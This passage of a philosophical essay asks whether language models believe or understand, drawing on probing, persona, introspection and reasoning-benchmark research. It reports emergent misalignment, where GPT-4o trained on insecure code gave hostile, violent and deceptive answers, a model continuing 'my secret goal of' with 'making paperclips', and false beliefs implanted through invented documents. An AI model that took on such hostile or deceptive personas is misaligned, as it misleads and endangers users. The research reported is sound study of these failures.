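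Slocum's results are a problem for the view that belief must respond to evidence. The researchers treated it as a sign of depth when a model kept defending the 450 °F claim against good arguments, but a person who did that after seeing the contradictions would look dogmatic. The model had been given 40,000 documents supporting the claim, though, and a person who had read that many cookbooks might be stubborn too. Stubborn people still have beliefs, so aiming at truth can't require always reaching it, or even always responding to good arguments.

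### Instrumental knowledge

A related dispute is whether models know anything. In *From Task Structures to World Models*, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul (2024) proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. A model that can use next-word prediction to summarise a report or solve a puzzle has picked up the structure of the task. They distinguish this from people's "worldly" knowledge, which rests on models of what the world is like and what causes what. They suggest that language models could recover some worldly knowledge, to the extent that their tasks demand it and their resources allow.

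Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson (2024) replied in *LLMs Don't Know Anything* that Yildirim and Paul treat a language model as an agent when it is only a model, a thing people use to represent something else. They also denied that a system could get causal understanding from the ability to predict.

The point about causes is a strong one. Someone who has watched a barometer for years can predict rain when the needle falls, but watching alone doesn't tell them whether pushing the needle down would make it rain. The network that predicted orbits well without finding Newton's law had a similar weakness. But a language model's training data also include people's reports of what happened when they intervened, such as what a drug did in a trial or how a program behaved after someone changed a line. A system that learns to predict those reports has to learn something about what causes what.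 Like anyone who reads about a trial, it has less direct evidence than someone who ran it.

Their other objection is harder to assess. A map of Paris contains information about Paris, but the map doesn't know anything, and adding streets to it won't help. If a language model is a map in this sense, its accuracy doesn't show that it knows anything. But a map can't plan a walk, or change the route when told that a bridge has closed. The more a system uses its information in this way, the less the comparison with a map explains. This favours Yildirim and Paul's modest notion of knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a model has worldly knowledge.

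### Which standards models meet

Current models meet the accuracy standard on settled facts. Probes can usually separate true statements from false ones when the model has to recall one or two facts, and models' success at answering questions would be inexplicable if most of their information were false.

Language models partly meet the coherence standard, and stronger models meet it better. Smolin and Wilder's results show this for behaviour. Researchers have also found representations inside models that handle negation, which the earliest probes failed to do, but a probe's reading can still change with the layer or the instructions.

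The evidence is weakest for uniformity. Truth directions generalize across many subjects but fail on counting, multi-step arithmetic and some kinds of dishonest answer. These failures may be due to the probes, since a better method might find a more uniform representation.

There is good but narrow evidence that models use the representation the probes detect. Marks and Tegmark could make a model mislabel statements by altering that representation, but a more demanding test would be whether the same change affects practical advice, such as whether to take an umbrella. The claims Slocum implanted affected models' code and estimates. This shows that what a model has learned guides what it does, but not that it does so through that representation.

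Researchers can run the internal tests only on models whose parameters they can examine, and most of these were well behind the best systems of their time. Representationalists therefore have little evidence about the internals of the most capable models and have to be cautious about them. Dispositionalists can test these models from the outside, and have good grounds for saying that the models believe many ordinary facts but only partly believe those they get right in one wording and wrong in another.

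## If there is a believer, is it the model, the character or the conversation?

Two sisters, Ana and Ruth, are meeting their mother at the airport, and each asks the same AI assistant when to leave. Ana has told it that the flight lands at six. Ruth, who misread the ticket, has told it eight. At the same moment, the assistant tells Ana that the flight lands at six and tells Ruth that it lands at eight. Both conversations use the same parameters and may be running on the same chip.

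In each conversation, the assistant does what someone with that belief would do. It would warn Ana against staying at work until half past six, but it wouldn't warn Ruth. But if we say "it believes the flight lands at six", "it" has to refer to something. If "it" is the model, then the model holds two beliefs that can't both be true.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, takes up this problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. According to Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he starts from the hundreds of emails he has received from people who think a new entity has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. They often name the entity, and Chalmers uses "Aura" as his example.

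### Quasi-belief

Chalmers wants to ask what Aura is without first settling whether a language model can believe anything. On views like Dennett's, a system believes something if we can successfully interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Chalmers uses this definition for what he calls a *quasi-belief*, so a system quasi-believes that the flight lands at six if we can interpret it as believing this. He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief, so even Searle could agree that the assistant quasi-believes what Ana told it.

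Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" applies even to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which he says can quasi-believe that a flat has a certain layout. Congdon complains that by this standard the chatbot ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the people typing to it, and that the term hides whatever separates ELIZA from a modern model. Being this broad would be a serious fault in a theory of belief, but the term is good enough for Chalmers's purpose, which is only to postpone the question of whether models really believe anything.

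Congdon's better objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs are too easy to overturn. If a user tells the assistant to act as a villain, what it seems to believe and want changes at once. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for quasi-beliefs, even if a model is inconsistent in some areas. But how consistent the behaviour is depends on what we are interpreting, and Ana's conversation is much more consistent than the model as a whole.

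### Parameters, chips and conversations

Chalmers considers four main candidates for the thing we talk to. They give different results for the sisters:

| Candidate | What it is | When it quasi-believes the flight lands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The function that the parameters define | At six and at eight |
| Hardware instance | Particular chips running the model | At six and at eight, if the same chips serve both sisters |
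| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever chips | At six for Ana's, at eight for Ruth's |
| Thread | A series of instances, each taking over the conversation's history from the one before | At six for Ana's, at eight for Ruth's |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. He is looking for something that processes what we type and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has a coherent set of the beliefs and desires it appears to have. He rules out the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different conversations. He rules out the hardware because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server also handles many other people's conversations.

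A virtual instance avoids both problems, but some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model. Chalmers thinks Ana would still be talking to the same thing after the switch, so he chooses the thread instead of the virtual instance. In the abstract for his Selfridge Lecture at Lehigh University, he describes what we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which a character's work self and home self share a body but not memories.

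The model still matters on this view. In both sisters' conversations, the assistant would name Canberra as the capital of Australia, because both conversations use the same parameters. So it seems natural to say that the model has the information about Canberra, while only Ana's conversation has the information that the flight lands at six. A thread can draw on both, so it is the simplest choice if we want one believer for everything the assistant tells Ana.

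The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies with the example of an online shopping cart, which is real and stays the same cart while we shop, even though it runs on computers around the world. This answers any worry about hardware, but Birch's main worry is that little connects one step of the computation to the next except the transcript and the similarity of the parameters, and that this is too weak a connection to make up a lasting mind.

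Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can use. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to the earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what passes along such links resembles an intention. In the rhyming experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the new line, a pattern for "rabbit" became active, and it influenced the words that led up to "rabbit".

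However, when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored numbers by running the model over the transcript again, and gets almost exactly the same ones. So the transcript and the parameters determine nearly everything in those links, and Birch had already counted both. But the plan for "rabbit" still helped to cause the words that followed, even though someone could reconstruct it, and Birch's description leaves out that kind of cause.

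Beckmann and Butlin also use the rhyme against Chalmers. Suppose the service switches to a different model after the words "His hunger". The new model has the words but not the old model's plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that one mind has replaced another, and that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread. Ana would hardly notice the switch, because the flight time is in the transcript and the new model would use it too. The two views differ much more over unfinished plans than over anything she has told the assistant.

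Congdon imagines two models that take turns writing a text, one token at a time, and expects that the text would still make sense. Beckmann and Butlin would presumably have to say that two minds were writing each sentence together, while Chalmers could say that one thread was writing it. It's hard to see what could show that either view is right.

### The assistant as an unfinished character

None of this explains who holds the beliefs if the assistant starts writing as a villain halfway through Ana's conversation, because the thread continues but its apparent beliefs change. Some supporters of the simulator view instead attribute the beliefs to the assistant character. Whether that makes sense depends on what post-training does to a model.

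One hypothesis is that the assistant is just another simulated character, and post-training only makes the model play it by default. A rival hypothesis is that post-training turns the model into a single agent whose own beliefs and goals can affect anything it writes. A mixed view is that the assistant is still a character, but post-training has tied it to the model more closely than any other.

In the essay *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) describes how loosely the assistant character was defined at first. A base model that continues a speech by Barack Obama can draw on a great deal of text about him. When developers first had a model continue a conversation with a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so there was no text about a real one to draw on. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a post on the debate, compares this to giving an actor half a page about a role and asking them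 to improvise. The model had to fill in the rest of the character, partly from what people had written about AI.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, gives examples that fit this account. The researchers inserted words about having to hide "my secret goal of" into Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded either answer, but both are easy to explain if the models were filling gaps in a character with material from their training text.

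If nostalgebraist is right, there may have been no fact about what the early assistant believed on many subjects. The training text of newer models contains much more information about the assistant character, because it includes years of writing by and about chatbots.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave at one narrow task makes it misbehave at many others. By Beckmann and Butlin's account, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Half of its answers expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect also didn't appear when the training data presented the insecure code as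 educational.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose a model starts out giving a weight of 0.999 to the assistant being careful and 0.001 to its being malicious. A careful assistant would write insecure code without being asked with probability 0.02, and a malicious one with probability 0.8. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.8 / 0.02 = 40. Starting at about 0.001, the odds rise to 0.04, then 1.6, then 64, so after three examples the weight of the malicious character is about 98%. If the user *asks* for insecure code, both characters would write it about equally often and the odds hardly change. (The numbers are invented, and training doesn't carry out this calculation as such.)

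This explains why the educational version is harmless, even though its code has the same kind of flaws. A theory that the model only learns to write bad code can't explain the hostile answers or the difference between the versions. But the result doesn't clearly favour the character hypothesis over the agent hypothesis. A single agent might also change its general outlook after being made to do harm, and might not change if it understood that the work was for a class. It is also a little surprising that the training favours a malicious character so strongly, since careless programmers write insecure code too.

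### Directions for character traits

To separate the two hypotheses, researchers looked for what changes inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher needs only a description of a trait, such as flattery, to find its pattern. Software prompts the model to show the trait in some answers and suppress it in others, then takes the difference between the average activity in each set, as with truth directions. Adding this persona vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it.

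In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. The vectors predicted how narrow training would shift a model's personality, and researchers could use them to control the shift. Miles Wang and colleagues found that a "toxic persona" pattern had the most influence on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

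Wang's finding favours the character hypothesis. Training on insecure code seems to have strengthened a pattern that the model already used for villains in other people's writing. If post-training had built a new agent with its own values, and the insecure code had corrupted them, we might expect to find the corruption in a new pattern. However, Marks and colleagues point out that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to recognise than new ones, so researchers may find more of them.

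*The Assistant Axis* (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, including an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. Although this activity consists of thousands of numbers, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

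Pushing a model away from the assistant end seemed to make it stop identifying itself as an AI. Emotional conversations could also move it away from that end without any intervention. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Post-training therefore appears to have selected a position among characters the base model could already represent, which again fits the character hypothesis. But the assistant is more than one of 275 roles, because it is at an extreme end of the most important direction and the model returns to it by default.

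Because of these findings, Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two other candidates, a persona within a single conversation and a persona across all of a model's conversations. The second would explain why the assistant refuses to help anyone with a poisoning, since Ana's and Ruth's conversations share that disposition. It doesn't fit the flight example well, because a single assistant across both conversations would again believe that the flight lands at six and at eight. Values and general knowledge may belong to a persona that many conversations share, while what a user says is specific to one conversation.

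The persona views would be stronger if a model's internal representation of truth changed with its character, but the evidence conflicts. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal direction separating true from false changed with the character the model was playing. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, role-play barely changed what a model represented as true, even when a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denied all knowledge of DNA. Characters have their own beliefs in a fairly strong sense if Lampinen's result holds generally, whereas Sturgeon's would make a character such as Darwin more like an actor's part, with the beliefs held by something behind it. Both results could be right, since the two groups may have given their models different kinds of roles.

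### How much post-training adds

Marks and colleagues argue that users of an assistant mostly interact with a character that the model learned to simulate in pretraining and that post-training refined, but they are unsure how much of the assistant's behaviour this explains. The views they describe range from one in which the model is like an operating system, with no goals of its own, to one in which it is like an alien creature wearing the assistant as a mask. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism might switch among characters to please the user, although no single character has that aim.

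One of their experiments counts against the view that the model only predicts text. They wrote a user's message proposing a coin toss in which heads meant the assistant would solve a dice problem and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. The model wrote "heads" with 88% probability and "tails" with 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it favoured whichever result led to the task the assistant preferred, while the base model usually gave each result about 50%.

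A good predictor of what users write should give a fair coin even odds, so the assistant's preferences affected text that belonged to the user. The agent hypothesis predicts this, since an agent's preferences could affect everything it writes. But Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may instead have leaked into the model's other characters. They also found that, without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats with the settings of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. A single agent with stable goals should still have recognised the request, so the two results fit the mixed view best.

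*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports a more direct test. The researchers trained the model on invented documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. If the model simply predicts what the Qwen3 character would say, it should then act as though the claim were true. It did so moderately when the false belief was harmless, but much less when the belief would hurt the user. Putting the same information in the prompt instead had no such effect. So the model's idea of its own character has some influence on its behavior, but with limits that a pure predictor of that character wouldn't obviously have.

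### Playing the assistant or being it

Chalmers says that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", meaning that the model's activity makes the assistant exist, whereas an actor's performance doesn't make Hamlet exist. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, replied by asking what Claude is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a dialogue. It seems odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, but it produces his lines in the same way as the assistant's. The science fiction author Ted Chiang makes a similar comparison when he argues against AI consciousness, considering a chatbot character as fictional as a Julius Caesar written by the same model (summarised in Toohey 2026, *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*).

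*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* distinguishes a simulated Kennedy from the AI assistant by how well each character fits the model's actual situation. A simulated Kennedy who tried to phone his wife or sign a cheque would find that he couldn't. If he looked at his own output, he would also notice that he knew every common programming language. The assistant expects users, files and a Python interpreter, and usually gets them. Training on tasks with real results should therefore push a model towards an accurate picture of itself, which is much closer to "I am an AI assistant" than to "I am Kennedy".

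This seems right, and it matters for belief. When the assistant runs a program expecting a certain result, it can find out that it was wrong and change what it does. A Kennedy who exists only in a dialogue never has to test anything. The difference is one of degree, though, because developers simply chose some parts of the assistant character, such as its name and sense of humour. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues instead that personas are fictional characters, and objects that realists can't explain how training would give a persona mental states. Training that rewards a model for getting real results may be part of the explanation, at least for beliefs about files and programs.

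### Whether a model can report its own states

We can't settle this just by asking the assistant what it is, because a model can describe its inner life in words it learned from people, whether or not the description is true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, tested a model's reports about itself by comparing them with something he had put there. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

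The model sometimes said that it did and named the concept. According to a web summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the strongest model succeeded in about 20% of trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best of the models he tested, but he calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

Later work suggests that detecting a change is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models often detected an injection without identifying the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models never reported an injection when there had been none. Detection was strongest when the model wrote as the post-trained assistant. This supports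 the mixed view, since post-training seems to have given the assistant character a connection to the model's own activity that other characters lack.

If a model rarely detects injected concepts but never gives false alarms, its "yes" is much stronger evidence than its "no". Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports it 20% of the time when it is there and never when it isn't. A report then makes it certain that a concept was injected. If the model reports nothing, the probability that a concept was injected falls only from 50% to about 44%. Denials may also be partly a habit from training. A later version of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%.

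So we shouldn't dismiss everything a model says about itself, but these experiments support only reports that a researcher can check against a known change. They don't support statements like "I have no beliefs" or "I am the same in every conversation", which a model could write because of its training text or because developers rewarded it for doing so. Even perfect introspection wouldn't settle whether Ana and Ruth are talking to one thing or two, because Ana's conversation contains no information about Ruth's unless the developer has given the assistant a shared memory.

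## Does success on hard tasks show understanding?

A model's description of itself is weak evidence about what goes on inside it, so most people judge whether it understands something by what it can do. Examiners likewise conclude that a student who passes a hard physics exam understands physics, because they know of no other way to pass. The same argument about machines is that a system does well on a task and nothing could do so well without understanding the subject, so the system must understand it.

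Most critics dispute the middle step. Block's lookup-table machine shows that a system could conceivably give good answers without understanding, but nobody could build that machine. A critic of a real system therefore has to find a shortcut that the system could actually be taking. In 2019 two groups of researchers found such shortcuts in BERT, and Bender relied on both results.

### Clues in the test

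In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which a system has to choose the missing premise of an argument. In one item, the argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The two possible premises are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do. BERT got 77% of the items right, and untrained people about 80%.

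Niven and Kao found that words like "not" appeared more often in the right premise than in the wrong one. They then added a copy of each item with its conclusion reversed, which made the other premise the right one. For example, if the conclusion is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right premise is that all other search engines redirect to it. In the enlarged test, "not" appeared in the wrong premise as often as in the right one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

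In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another. It scored 84% on the usual test, but they suspected that it mostly checked whether the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That method gives the right answer for "The judge and the doctor slept" and "The judge slept", but the wrong one for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". On items of the second kind, BERT scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it was following a wrong rule.

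Bender and Koller were right that BERT's scores didn't show comprehension. But BERT had trained on thousands of items from the same sources as the test items, so it could pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. McCoy and colleagues also found that it did much better after training on some of the difficult sentences. A newer model that hasn't trained for a particular test can't learn its quirks in this way, though its training data from the web may include the test itself.

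Newer models have also failed altered items. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman changed a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original, someone who can't see inside should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story explained what a transparent bag lets people see. The model may have had more trouble working out what a person could see than what that person would believe, so a failure on an altered item needs as much interpretation as a success on the original.

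### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. They tested models that write out their working before they answer: o3-mini, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

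Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to zero with more. Around the point of collapse, they wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

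Shojaee and colleagues reported even worse results on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, though it could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. They suggest that examples with more pairs are rarer on the web, which would mean that the models depended on familiarity with the puzzle.

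*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked the models wrong on these cases. They dropped them, but replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

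Lawsen also argued that models stop early on Hanoi because the list of moves is so long. The table shows its length, using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and never corrects itself.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect solution, 99% per move | Perfect solution, 99.9% per move |
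| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 | 0.03% |

Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, so the limit can't have stopped the models at eight disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests the models misjudge how many tokens they have. That might explain why they would stop early, but not why they typically made a wrong move by around move 40 with eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks.

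Ordinary mistakes explain the failures better. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the models have the right plan but make mistakes in carrying it out. A first error around the 40th move is about what one would expect from a model that gets 98% of moves right. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a version of the puzzle with scrambled disk labels, which would make a memorised list of moves useless. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the accuracy curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

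*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting it into single moves and taking a vote on each. A person who tried to recite even 255 moves without paper would probably slip too, and nobody would conclude that they hadn't understood the puzzle.

However, slips don't explain everything. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used another of Apple's puzzles, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces change places. They supplied the solution method and asked for one move at a time. Most moves gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 no trouble, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, so voting only confirmed the mistake. Different models got stuck in different positions. Someone who had fully grasped the method might lose their place now and then, but wouldn't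 keep going wrong at the same spot. (Both models were running at low reasoning effort. Letting them look eight moves ahead fixed many of the errors.)

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and they cite the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools without comprehension. They are right that the program is weak evidence of understanding, because writing one is a standard exercise for beginners. But their own experiment gave the models the method in the prompt, so it can't show that the models were unable to work it out themselves.

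Later models get further, but they still have limits. On a task that required looking up numbers and keeping a running total, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet could manage 432. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth level of a Tower of Hanoi test.

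### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can show that a *person* understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. A teacher can't check every poem a student might call a haiku, but a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the ways people misunderstand haikus, such as thinking that the middle line has eight syllables.

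To put this formally, let *f* be an interpretation of a concept, which labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f** be the correct one. Let *F* be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

*f* in *F*, and *f*(*x*) = *f**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, together imply *f* = *f**.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*, so a model that misunderstands haikus in a way no person would can get every question in *S* right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

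"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had the definition right, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example, 40% at editing one, and about 27% at judging whether something was an example. (The paper gives this last figure as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme.

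Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Some tasks were matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. People also learn definitions they can't apply, which is why exams include problems. The researchers anticipated this objection by simulating stricter exams that also required several correct classifications. Passing these made a model only modestly more likely to get further questions right.

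All seven models had appeared by early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Results also varied widely among models at the time. When the researchers asked models whether examples they had produced themselves were valid, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. Whatever the exact numbers, the argument about exams gives a reason to distrust inferring a model's ability at one thing from its success at another, even if the two always go together in people.

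### A proof that nobody had written

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that its author already knows, so in principle a model could sometimes find the answer by spotting a pattern or making a lucky guess, without being able to prove it. A model can't produce a correct proof of an open problem this way.

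In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The question is whether any assignment of yes or no to the variables meets every condition. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments. Faster methods than trying them all have long existed, but under the hypothesis there was a limit to how fast a method could be. For some constant *c* greater than zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest instances.

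Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The exponent is *n* times 1/√log *n*, a factor that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So for any positive constant *c*, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, and the hypothesis is false. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, it is about 0.27 for a million variables and doesn't halve until *n* reaches 10^24. Nobody could have noticed the improvement by running the algorithm on examples, so showing it took an argument that covers every *n*.

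The system can't have retrieved this proof, since hundreds of papers depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation surprised Ramamohan Paturi, a leading expert on it. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports his surprise, and adds that Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis too. Retrieval did explain a result from a year earlier, when OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers. A website had listed the problems as open only because its owner didn't know of a solution.

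A lookup table also can't explain this proof, because nobody had thought of it before. Block denied his lookup-table machine any credit for its puns because a programmer had already thought of each one.

It is less obvious what happens to the charge of recombination, since every proof combines known steps. Suppose a proof needs 60 steps and there are 20 plausible ones to choose from each time. That makes about 10^78 sequences, nearly all of them useless, and a system that joined steps haphazardly would never find a good one, even with a perfect checker to reject the failures. It needs something that favours steps that lead somewhere. If "recombination" includes choosing well among 10^78 possibilities, mathematicians do it too, and the word is no longer a criticism. (OpenAI's proof also came before the check. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*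 quotes the company as saying that the result was "subsequently verified in Lean", a proof-checking language.)

The refutation rules out the view that a model only copies, looks up or shuffles text. It also counts against the broader claim that models always succeed by surface tricks, because a trick that produces a valid argument about every instance of 3-SAT would have to be sensitive to what makes such arguments valid.

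### What a proof leaves open

The variables in 3-SAT don't stand for anything in particular, so a system could refute the hypothesis without any of its words referring to a coconut or a bear. Such a refutation wouldn't answer Bender and Koller's point about physical things, and LeCun could still call mathematics a favourable case for a machine that works with symbols.

A proof can be valid without anyone having meant something by it, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. This makes proofs an unusually clear example of the distinction Lin (2026) draws in *Six misconceptions about large language models* between competence at a task and agency. Lin warns against treating competence as evidence of agency. How a system responds when a reader is confused would be better evidence of whether it wants to get something across.

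The News International also reports that Russell Impagliazzo, another of the researchers behind the hypothesis, would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain their thinking. Experts worried that AI results come without deeper explanations. Mathematicians expect someone who understands a proof to be able to say which idea makes it succeed and where else that idea might apply. One can ask a model the same questions, and its answers would be evidence that the proof alone doesn't provide. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

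A second system's success would be more informative if it solved the problem in a different way. After an OpenAI model disproved another conjecture of Erdős, about distances between points, Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos could too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* says that Mythos often used a different argument. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that either model had stored a particular proof.

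### Where strong models still fail

Someone who can prove a deep theorem can also count, but models don't always fit this pattern. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a typical frontier model counted up to 317 items with a few errors, and then its accuracy collapsed within a narrow range. Another could count up to 89 copies of the letter *a* when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. Letting models reason first typically made no difference, though it used over 200 times as many tokens. A child who can count apples on a red cloth can also count them on a blue one, so what these models do isn't quite what we call counting.

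Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models part of a hidden logical formula and 32 rows of data, and asked for the next term. To find it, a model has to work out the effect of the known terms on every row and cancel it. With 15 known terms, Sol 5.6 got 10 of 10 right and Opus 4.8 got 6 of 10. With 127 known terms, each got 3 of 100. When the models could write and run code, Sol got 50 of 50 and Opus got 49 of 50.

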